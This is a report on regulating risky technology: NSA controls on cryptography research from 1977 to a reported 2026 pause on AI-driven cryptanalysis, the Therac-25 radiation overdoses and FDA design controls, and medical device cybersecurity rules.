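The government had stronger powers over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reasons or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and a lot of press coverage, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

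Research funding was another possible means of control. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of university research, agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF kept the right to fund them even if the NSA objected, and would not accept a negative opinion without reasons.

The NSA struggled to use this arrangement well because reviewers had to recognise a dangerous project from its proposal. They had earlier approved Rivest's application for a grant that later funded work on RSA. According to the internal history, the proposal was worded so generally that the agency "did not spot the threat". When Rivest and Adleman applied for new grants in 1980, Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing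 that his work would be classified.

The NSF funded both Rivest and Adleman. Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to 60 days if the NSF wanted to review it. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest. MIT also considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

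### Inman's appeal and the Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman thought the main buyers of encryption were governments and drug dealers, so he was puzzled that academics cared about it and went to California to ask them why. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them. He left understanding their reasons but still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break.

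An NSA panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. He appears to have tried the law first, and was left with voluntary cooperation when that failed. According to the NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect academic freedom.

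In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they had to rely on the NSA's account of the danger. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

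Their 1981 proposal worked as follows:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which subjects it wanted to see.
2. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

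Authors and journals could ignore the request at any stage. Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA could also cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. The scheme never became compulsory, but Davida had good reason to worry because he had already been subject to a secrecy order.

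By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, a respectable number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how those cases were resolved. But this is weak evidence that authors would have given up something important, since the other 44 or so papers raised no problem. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Hellman pointed out another gap, since researchers usually gave many talks about a result before submitting it to a journal.

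Susan Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the new arrangement to the NIH's 1976 rules for recombinant DNA, as another case of scientists losing their freedom from government control. But the two had very different aims. The NIH told biologists how to do experiments and left them free to publish the results, while the NSA did not mind what research mathematicians did as long as the wrong people did not read about it.

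The review scheme depended on the field being small. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and the NSA understood their work as well as they did. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the system "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Inman also came to think the danger had been smaller than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods slowly, so the NSA lost less intelligence than it had expected. By 2014 he was as worried about weak security in private companies as Hellman had been in the 1970s, and said he would now want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Hellman still thought most of his decisions were right, but said he regretted making them partly out of ego and without trying hard enough to understand the other side.

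### How the Clipper chip worked

By the early 1990s, digital telephones and cheap processors had made it likely that ordinary people would soon encrypt their calls. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt calls but give the police a way to listen. Government agencies would hold each chip's key in escrow and release it only with legal authorisation.

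The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Its keys were 80 bits long, so a brute-force search would have taken about 17 million times as long as for DES. The weakness was deliberate and lay in how the chip handled keys:

1. The factory gave each chip a serial number and a permanent key of its own. It split that key into two parts, one for NIST and one for the Treasury Department.
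2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a fresh key for that call.
3. Each chip encrypted the call's key with its own permanent key, added its serial number and sent both along with the call.
4. Police with authority for a wiretap would read the serial number and take it to the two agencies. With both parts of the permanent key, they could recover the call's key and listen.

Because the key was split, a corrupt official in one agency could not have unlocked anybody's calls with that agency's part alone. Suppose a chip's key is 0110. The factory picks a random number, 1011, for one agency and gives the other 1101. Flipping the bits of the first number wherever the second has a 1 gives back the key, 0110. Someone who has only one of the numbers learns nothing about the key.

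### Why almost nobody bought it

Civil liberties groups, computer companies and many cryptographers, including Diffie, opposed the plan. Some objected to the government holding people's keys under any safeguards. Others objected that outsiders could not examine a secret cipher, and people still remembered the suspicions about DES. Stored keys would also be a target for attackers, as RFC 1984 argued three years later. The FBI and the NSA replied that without something like Clipper, criminals and foreign spies would soon be able to talk without any risk of a wiretap.

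The government did not make the chip compulsory, so its adoption depended on people choosing to buy it. AT&T put it into a device that plugged into a telephone and cost more than $1,000, and the person at the other end needed one too. This was another example of the network effect, so Clipper had little to offer its first customers. Foreign buyers had an obvious reason to avoid a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and the Americans who cared enough about privacy to pay for encryption were often the people most bothered by escrow. Free encryption software was already available. The largest buyer was the government itself, which hoped its orders would create a market.

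In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat the escrow. His result embarrassed the government, but the chip would probably have failed anyway, because criminals could simply use other encryption. A voluntary safeguard of this kind works only on people who accept it, and the administration could not make others accept it without banning the alternatives.

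### The end of strict export controls

The government did have power over companies that wanted to sell abroad, because US law treated strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Many therefore wrote a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. At 90 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine that EFF and its partners built in 1998, trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds.

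Export controls restrained cryptography more effectively than Clipper because companies could not ignore them. But they weakened security more for ordinary customers abroad than for foreign governments, which could write their own strong software or buy it from a company outside the United States. Ordinary customers were more likely to use whatever came with the browser. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and researchers challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech.

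In 1996 the administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. For a time it also offered easier export terms to companies that planned to build key recovery into their products, an attempt to get escrow through trade policy. In January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits, so companies could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a technical review.

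Software makers did not fully remove export-strength keys after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and many websites into falling back on these weak keys. Some of the people exposed were Americans, whom the rules had never required to use weak encryption.

### The request to AI companies in 2026

The NSA's December 2026 advisory followed months of private talks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. The administration asked them to pause the work.

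VandeHei could not establish whether all of the companies agreed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who say that all three did. One says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and both say Google's work nearly stopped in November. Anthropic still published its lattice attack in November, so any pause apparently did not extend to releasing finished work of that kind.

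OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards so that their models, including those used only inside the companies, will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies defended the research as a way to give defenders more time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This defence is compatible with observing a temporary pause, but it does not suggest that the companies support one.

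Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure, because people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. She opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, since people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is consistent with the history of SIKE, a cryptographic method that researchers broke before many people relied on it.

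Her argument is weaker for systems already in use. Replacing a method that protects banks and browsers takes years, and anyone who steals an attack on that method can use it until the replacement is finished. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A pause does help against theft, since nobody can steal a result that hasn't been produced.

The NSA is considering draft rules that would go further. According to Geo News, they would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users can do with AI in this area. Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.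 Others are unhappy, and one of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to see it.

A first look would also let the NSA exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. The agency has wanted this kind of advantage before, when IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret after talking to the NSA. But in December 2026, the agency warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

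### Why 2026 is not 1981

The NSA is asking for more than it did in 1981, and the companies it is asking can agree more easily than the academics could. In 1981 the knowledge was spread among a few dozen academics, whose careers depended on publishing and who could invoke the First Amendment. Any one of them could have released a result alone. In 2026 the most sensitive findings appear to be inside two or three companies, which are used to keeping secrets and can order their staff to stop work. The companies also have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which according to VandeHei has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models.

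Secrecy makes the new arrangement harder to judge. Academics argued about the 1981 proposal in public, Davida published his dissent, and anyone could learn how many papers the NSA had received. In 2026, outsiders know about the pause mostly from anonymous sources and cannot check whether a company has kept to it.

The two efforts also had different targets. In the 1970s the NSA worried most about ciphers too strong for it to break, so its interests conflicted with those of people who wanted better protection. The recent work finds weaknesses in cryptography that Americans use every day. Companies, their customers and the NSA all have reason to keep an attack from criminals, at least until that cryptography is replaced.

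Rediscovery is the main threat to the pause, as it was to the secrecy of the 1970s. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography to itself for only a few years before Diffie and Hellman discovered it independently. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

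The available time may be short. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If the same gap holds in cryptography, a Chinese laboratory could reach Anthropic's October position by January 2027. That is probably before Anthropic and OpenAI will have finished moving their own systems to safer methods, and many other organisations will take longer. The gap in cryptography could be wider than 90 days, because breaking encryption may take far more computing power than matching a model's general abilities. But a pause among American companies does not widen it, and leaves them less able to warn others about what a rival might find.

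## Medical devices: from the Therac-25 overdoses to required design controls

Unlike the NSA, whose requests cryptographers could ignore, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop companies from selling a medical device in the US. Congress gave the FDA broad power over devices in 1976, but for the next twenty years the agency's manufacturing rules covered how companies built and stored a device, not how they designed it. During that time, a badly designed radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses.

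### The 1976 law and the 510(k) route

A 1938 law let the FDA act against dangerous or fraudulent devices already on sale, but it did not require companies to submit devices for review before selling them. The agency required such review for a few products, such as contact lenses and bone cement, by classifying them as drugs. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, was introduced in late 1970. By 1975 there had been reports of at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Congress was also worried about failing pacemakers.

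The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices into three classes:

- **Class I** devices, such as surgeons' gloves, need only general rules on matters like labelling, registration and manufacturing.
- **Class II** devices need more than the general rules, and enough is known about them to write a performance standard. But the law said only that the FDA "may" write one.
- **Class III** devices support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and nobody knows enough to write an adequate standard. Their makers must send the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for its approval.

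Most Class II devices reach the market by an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. The maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling a device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale. Congress expected to protect patients mainly through rules that applied after a device went on sale, and did not intend 510(k) to be a major safety check.

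510(k) is weak because equivalence to an old device shows safety only if the old device was safe. When the FDA first sorted existing devices into classes, it looked at the risks of each type and did not test individual products. A pump from 1975 could therefore be the comparison for a pump in 1980, and that pump the comparison for another in 1985, even if no one had shown that the first was safe. The Institute of Medicine points out that the FDA must accept any lawfully marketed device as a comparison, so one mistaken clearance can lead to others.

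The Therac-25 came to the US market through premarket notification, the 510(k) route. It did much the same job as older machines, but its makers had changed the safety mechanisms.

### Replacing hardware interlocks with software

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that used a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much of the X-rays that this treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as large as electron treatment did. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the machine fired the large current without the target and filter in place, it could kill the patient.

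Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both were based on machines that could run without a computer, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks, which are circuits or mechanical devices that physically prevent an unsafe action. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for many of these safety functions and left out some of the hardware interlocks.

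One person wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the earlier programs and leaving little documentation. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure.

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. A normal single dose was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. These are the six known overdoses, with doses estimated afterwards:

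| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm. |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | The patient died of cancer, but would otherwise have needed a new hip. |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | The patient needed skin grafts and survived. |
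| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | The patient died of the overdose after five months. |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | The patient died of the overdose after three weeks. |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | The patient, already terminally ill, died of complications in April. |

### One overdose, step by step

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the cancer centre in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator was experienced and typed fast.

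1. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, since most treatments used X-rays, and went on to the bottom line of the screen. The software took this to mean that she had finished.
2. It began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line, all within those eight seconds.
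4. One part of the program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. Another part, which controlled the beam settings, had stopped checking for corrections after setting the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray settings.
5. The software did not check whether the two matched. The screen showed the corrected treatment and the words "beam ready", so she turned the beam on.

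The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose of only 6 units, out of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and operators could restart it by pressing one key, so she pressed it.

The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second beam hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

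Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled that AECL also denied knowing of any other overdoses, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton eight months earlier. The company suggested an electrical problem, but outside engineers found none. The hospital resumed using the machine on 7 April.

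Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine fatally injured a second man. Hager took the machine out of service, and he and the operator worked out that the fault appeared only if she made the correction quickly. AECL's engineer still couldn't reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

### How the manufacturer responded

This was at least the third time AECL had settled too quickly on an explanation. After the first overdose, its engineers told the hospital in Marietta that the suspected fault was impossible. After the second, they blamed a switch failure they could not reproduce, changed the switch system and claimed to have reduced the hazard by "at least five orders of magnitude". The hospital in Yakima relied partly on that claim when it decided that the machine had probably not caused its patient's burns.

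Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL in November 1985 to add an independent check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not do so at that time. Its first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The letter did not mention the danger to patients, so the FDA made the company send another.

The sixth overdose came from a different bug. The software used a counter to record whether it still needed to check the turntable, and zero meant that no check was needed. The counter went up by one on every pass through a setup routine, but its maximum was 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima apparently pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents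 would have prevented this one, but nobody had installed them in the nine months between.

In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final repair plan added an independent turntable sensor and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse. Ed Miller, an FDA official, could not be certain that these repairs had removed every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

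The older Therac-20 is good evidence for that confidence. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that new students kept blowing the machine's fuses. He traced the problem to unusual editing on the console and found the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on, so the bug only blew fuses.

This is unusually clear evidence that a safeguard prevented harm, because the same mistake occurred with and without it. Manufacturers already knew how to build the safeguard, which was standard, but the Therac-25's designers removed it because they trusted the software that replaced it. They did not face the problem Collingridge described, in which nobody can foresee the danger early enough.

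### The 44 per cent finding

In January 1990 the FDA published a study of device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989. The agency attributed about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to design errors, and said that adequate design controls might have prevented them. The faulty products ranged from patient lifts to pacemakers. Under the FDA's manufacturing rules, which dated from 1978, a factory could comply fully and still build a device with a dangerous design.

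That November, Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act, which allowed the FDA to regulate the design process. FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) cites the recall findings as the basis for the change, though officials had also seen from the Therac-25 accidents what poor software design could do. The Act came after the overdoses at Tyler and Yakima, and the rule took almost six more years. It took effect on 1 June 1997, and companies had another year before the FDA would penalise them for failing to follow the design controls.

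The 44 per cent figure was a good reason to look at design, but it covers problems that led to recalls, not injuries, and it relies on the FDA's judgment of what companies might have avoided. The agency found it even more striking that design errors caused over 90 per cent of software-related device failures between the 1983 and 1991 fiscal years. But software does not wear out, and copying it rarely introduces a fault, so nearly every software failure will be a design failure.

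### An infusion pump under design controls

The rule covers all Class II and III devices and a few in Class I, including any that run on software. FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) describes it as a framework that each company fills in with its own procedures. The rule does not specify what companies must build.

Suppose a company wants to make a pump that slowly pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient's vein. The figures in this example are invented.

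1. **User needs and planning.** Nurses want a steady flow and a pump that can travel with the patient between wards. The company writes a plan that assigns the work and sets dates for reviews.
2. **Design inputs.** Engineers turn these needs into requirements that someone can test. "Steady" becomes a flow within 5 per cent of the chosen rate. "Portable" becomes a weight below 2 kg and four hours of battery life.
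3. **Design outputs.** The drawings, parts list and software describe a pump that should meet the requirements. The syringe releases 0.5 ml for each millimetre that its plunger moves, so at a setting of 10 ml an hour the motor must push it 20 mm an hour.
4. **Verification.** The company checks the outputs against the inputs. A tester sets the pump to 10 ml an hour and collects 10.3 ml of water in an hour. That is 3 per cent too much, so the pump passes.
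5. **Review.** At planned stages, people from each department involved look for problems, along with at least one person who is not directly responsible for that stage.
6. **Validation.** Nurses try pumps from the first production run on a simulated ward. Several mean to enter 10.0 but miss the decimal point and enter 100. The pump accurately delivers ten times the intended dose. It meets its specification but not the nurses' needs, so the company adds a requirement that the pump ask for confirmation of unusually high rates, and repeats the affected steps.
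7. **Transfer.** The company turns the design into instructions that the factory can follow, and checks that ordinary workers and machines can produce the same pump.
8. **Changes.** Two years later a buyer finds a cheaper, slightly wider syringe, which releases 0.6 ml per millimetre. With the old software, a setting of 10 ml an hour would now deliver 12. The company must test and approve the change before making it, as it must with a software update.
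9. **Design history file.** The company keeps the records of all this, so that an engineer who joins later can find out why the motor moves at 20 mm an hour.

In *Design Controls*, a set of FDA training slides, Tartal sums up verification as "I made the product correctly" and validation as "I made the correct product". The distinction is useful because a company can test a pump thoroughly against the wrong requirements.

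The FDA guidance describes real failures at these steps. One company fixed a sticking ventilator valve by making its disc slightly heavier, and did little testing because the change was small. The heavier disc broke the valve's cage, which was more dangerous than the sticking. Another company sold a feeding pump that behaved erratically, but had no copy of the source code because a contractor had written it and left after a dispute. The company had no practical way to repair the software, and all known pumps were destroyed in the recall.

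A third company discovered late in development that its X-ray software could fail and overexpose patients. It found the problem before any patients were affected, but it had to add an expensive independent timer. If it had analysed the risks earlier, it could probably have included a backup more cheaply.

### Would the rule have stopped the Therac-25?

Design controls would have made AECL's methods much harder to defend. The company told the FDA in 1986 that it had no single test plan for the software, and reviewers complained about missing specifications. Under the later rule, AECL would have needed written requirements, test results and, in nearly every case, a risk analysis, and it would have had to keep these records for FDA inspectors.

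But the rule would not have required a hardware interlock. AECL could have complied by documenting its one-in-100-billion estimate and recording a meeting about it. Ordinary testing might also have missed a fault that appeared only when someone corrected one field within eight seconds. Trials with fast, experienced operators would have had a better chance of finding it, and an independent reviewer might have asked what would happen if the software was wrong. I think these steps would probably have helped, though much would have depended on whether the managers were willing to listen.

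Leveson and Turner also object to safety standards more generally, because a company may stop looking for hazards once it has met them. They put more faith in users, who found the Therac-25's faults and pressed AECL to fix them. Users were essential, but they could act only after the machine had hurt someone, and the hospitals did not know about one another's accidents. At the time, the law required manufacturers to report serious injuries to the FDA but did not require hospitals to report anything. Congress also made hospitals report in 1990.

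### The 2026 rule

The requirements have lasted. On 2 February 2026 a new regulation replaced the 1996 one and adopted ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* lists nearly the same design steps as before, from inputs to changes. The design history file is now the "design and development file", and companies must manage risk throughout the process. The FDA had already made the 1996 rule broadly consistent with international standards, so the change is fairly modest. It mainly helps companies that sell in several countries.

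### Did design controls reduce harm?

Annual medical device recalls rose by 97 per cent between the 2003 and 2012 fiscal years, to 1,190, according to ECRI's *CDRH Report* (2014). Design and software were still among the most frequent causes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Device Recalls Increased 97% Over Past 10 Years* attributes 36 per cent of recalls from 2010 to 2012 to design failures, including those in software. The FDA thought that it and the industry could prevent up to 400 recalls a year by addressing the main causes, according to Mondaq's *medical device recalls increased by 97 over 10 year period*.

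Comparing the 36 per cent with the earlier 44 per cent doesn't show whether design controls helped, because the two studies classified problems differently. A share can also mislead even when the categories match. Suppose design causes 44 of 100 recalls and everything else causes 56. If design recalls fall by half, to 22, and the others fall to 20, design's share rises to 52 per cent, although both kinds of problem have become much rarer.

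The total number of recalls is no better as a measure of safety. FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) counts corrections as well as removals, so a recall may mean that a company repaired a device or changed its label. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (2011), companies usually start recalls themselves, and a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The FDA attributed the increase in recalls partly to greater awareness among manufacturers and to its own safety efforts. Good design records could also lead to more recalls, because they make it easier to trace a fault to every product that shares it.

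Devices that have been on the market for more than five years are also recalled more often than newer ones, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Paradoxical FDA Recalls Report Credits Industry Collaboration For Improved Quality*. Some recalls in 2003 must therefore have involved products that companies designed before the rule existed. This explains the 2012 figures less well, because the rule had been in force for fifteen years by then.

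Later data do not show whether design problems became less common. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Recalls Decoded*, a blog's analysis of the FDA's database, covers 58,374 recall events from 2002 to June 2026. It attributes 13.0 per cent to device design, the largest identified cause, and 5.9 per cent to software design. Together they are about half of the 36 per cent reported for 2010 to 2012, but the difference may come from how the blog sorted the causes. The analysis also combines all 24 years into one figure, so it cannot show a trend.

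A better measure would be injuries from design faults per million uses of a device. Nobody could have calculated that for the years before the rule, because the FDA heard about so few injuries. Leveson and Turner cite a GAO study which found that the agency knew of less than 1 per cent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If hospitals had started reporting 2 per cent instead of 1, recorded injuries would have doubled even if no device had become more dangerous.

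There is no good comparison group either. The rule applied to all the riskier devices at once, and most of the exempt ones are too simple to compare usefully with pacemakers or infusion pumps. Design controls probably prevented some injuries, since they require companies to look for the kinds of mistake that had hurt people before, but the recall data cannot show how many.

The evidence for the Therac-20's interlocks is much stronger, yet design controls do not require that kind of independent hardware. Leveson revisited the accidents thirty years later in *The Therac-25* and found that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

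## Medical devices: security and software changes planned before sale

Design controls made manufacturers look for their own mistakes, but US law long had no specific requirement to protect a device from deliberate interference. *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin et al., 2008) examined a defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. Doctors adjust such devices by radio after they are implanted, and the researchers found that they could control this one by radio too. They could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off treatment, and induce fibrillation, a dangerous heart rhythm that defibrillators are meant to stop (slides by Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008, *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*).

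Securing an implant is harder than securing an office computer. Encryption uses battery power, and replacing the battery requires surgery. A device that rejects commands from strangers might also reject commands from an emergency doctor who doesn't have the right key. Engineers can balance security, battery life and emergency access much more easily before the device is implanted.

### Advice that makers could ignore

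The FDA issued guidance in 2014 on the security information that device makers should include in their applications, and in 2016 on security after sale. Neither was binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it.

The best available figure, from *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, is that only 2.13 per cent of medical devices came with a description of their cybersecurity features as of 2016. Some makers may have built in protections without describing them, so this is a poor measure of how secure the devices were. But it means that a hospital choosing between two pumps could seldom compare their security.

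### The 2017 pacemaker correction

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, published claims about security flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. St. Jude disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott then bought St. Jude and released two security fixes. The first, in January 2017, went automatically to the transmitters that patients kept at home. The second, in August 2017, was for the pacemakers, about 465,000 of which were in patients in the United States.

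A skilled attacker near the patient could have sent commands to the pacemaker or drained its battery by repeatedly waking its radio, according to CISA (2017). Abbott's update limited the commands the pacemaker would accept by radio and added protection against repeated waking.

Installing the update took about three minutes, but the patient had to visit a clinic. For 465,000 people, that is more than 23,000 hours, not counting travel or the conversation with a doctor. Pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 came with the update already installed.

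The update could also erase a pacemaker's settings or, at worst, stop it working. Abbott's medical advisers suggested that patients who depended on their pacemaker might have the update somewhere with temporary pacing equipment. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the FDA and Abbott did not recommend removing the devices as a precaution.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25 per cent of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, and none of them had a pacing failure. That is low take-up for a security fix, but nobody had reported an attack that harmed a patient, so some doctors and patients could reasonably decide that even a small risk from the update was not worth taking.

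According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026), no injuries or deaths have been reported from any of the flaws in the FDA's 18 cybersecurity alerts between June 2013 and January 2025. This is reassuring, although doctors might mistake an attack on a pacemaker for ordinary heart trouble.

In June 2019 the FDA warned that attackers might be able to change the settings of some Medtronic insulin pumps and give a patient too much insulin or too little. Unlike Abbott, which could update its pacemakers, Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled 11 models. Makers have to decide during design whether a device will be able to accept secure updates, before they know which flaws they will need to fix.

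### What section 524B requires

Congress made security a legal requirement in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. The section, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, took effect on 29 March 2023 and covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly, and in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) it counts even a USB port that a technician uses briefly for servicing, because someone could connect the device to the internet through it.

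The maker of such a device has three main duties:

- **Plan for vulnerabilities.** The application must explain how the maker will find and deal with security flaws after sale, including how it will disclose them and work with outsiders who report them.
- **Design for security and supply updates.** The maker must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible.
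- **List the software components.** The maker must give the FDA a "software bill of materials", which includes commercial and open-source components.

The first duty gives researchers a better way to disclose flaws than the one used in the St. Jude case. They can report a flaw to the maker under an agreed procedure, and the maker can prepare a fix before the public hears about it.

Component lists help because device makers reuse a lot of software written by others. In December 2021 the FDA warned about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many products, including medical devices, use to record events. A company with 30 products and no component lists would have to investigate all 30. With accurate lists, it could search for "Log4j" and start fixing the products that contain it. The list alone does not make a device safer, and the law requires makers to give it to the FDA but not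 to hospitals.

The law lets the maker decide how often to release regular updates, but the maker has to justify the schedule. The FDA says a connected thermometer might need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, since a fault in the robot could do much more harm. But an attacker might use the thermometer to reach other devices on the hospital's network, so the maker has to consider the risk to those devices too.

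### How the FDA can refuse a device

Christian Espinosa, whose company sells cybersecurity services to device makers, says section 524B gives the FDA explicit authority to refuse to accept an application without the required information. The section is less direct, since it states that applicants "shall include" the information but has no separate clause about refusal.

The FDA can also turn down a device after reviewing it. Its guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the maker's data did not resolve the problem, the FDA would probably refuse 510(k) clearance because the software was not "substantially equivalent" to the older product.

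This partly corrects the weakness of 510(k) comparisons. The old alarm may have been adequate when few people could reach a hospital's network. The FDA now considers how threats have changed since then, so the new alarm needs more protection than the old one had.

### Comparing the advice with the law

There seems to be no figure for the period since 2023 comparable to the 2.13 per cent from 2016. A new count would probably be much higher because makers now have to submit security documents, but the increase would mainly show that they had submitted them.

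According to Menon's list, the FDA issued eight alerts from 2020 to 2022, but only one from the start of 2023 to the end of January 2025. The new law should not be credited with this drop, because most devices in use were older than the law and the FDA chooses which flaws deserve an alert. A law that makes companies look harder for flaws could also increase the number of alerts at first.

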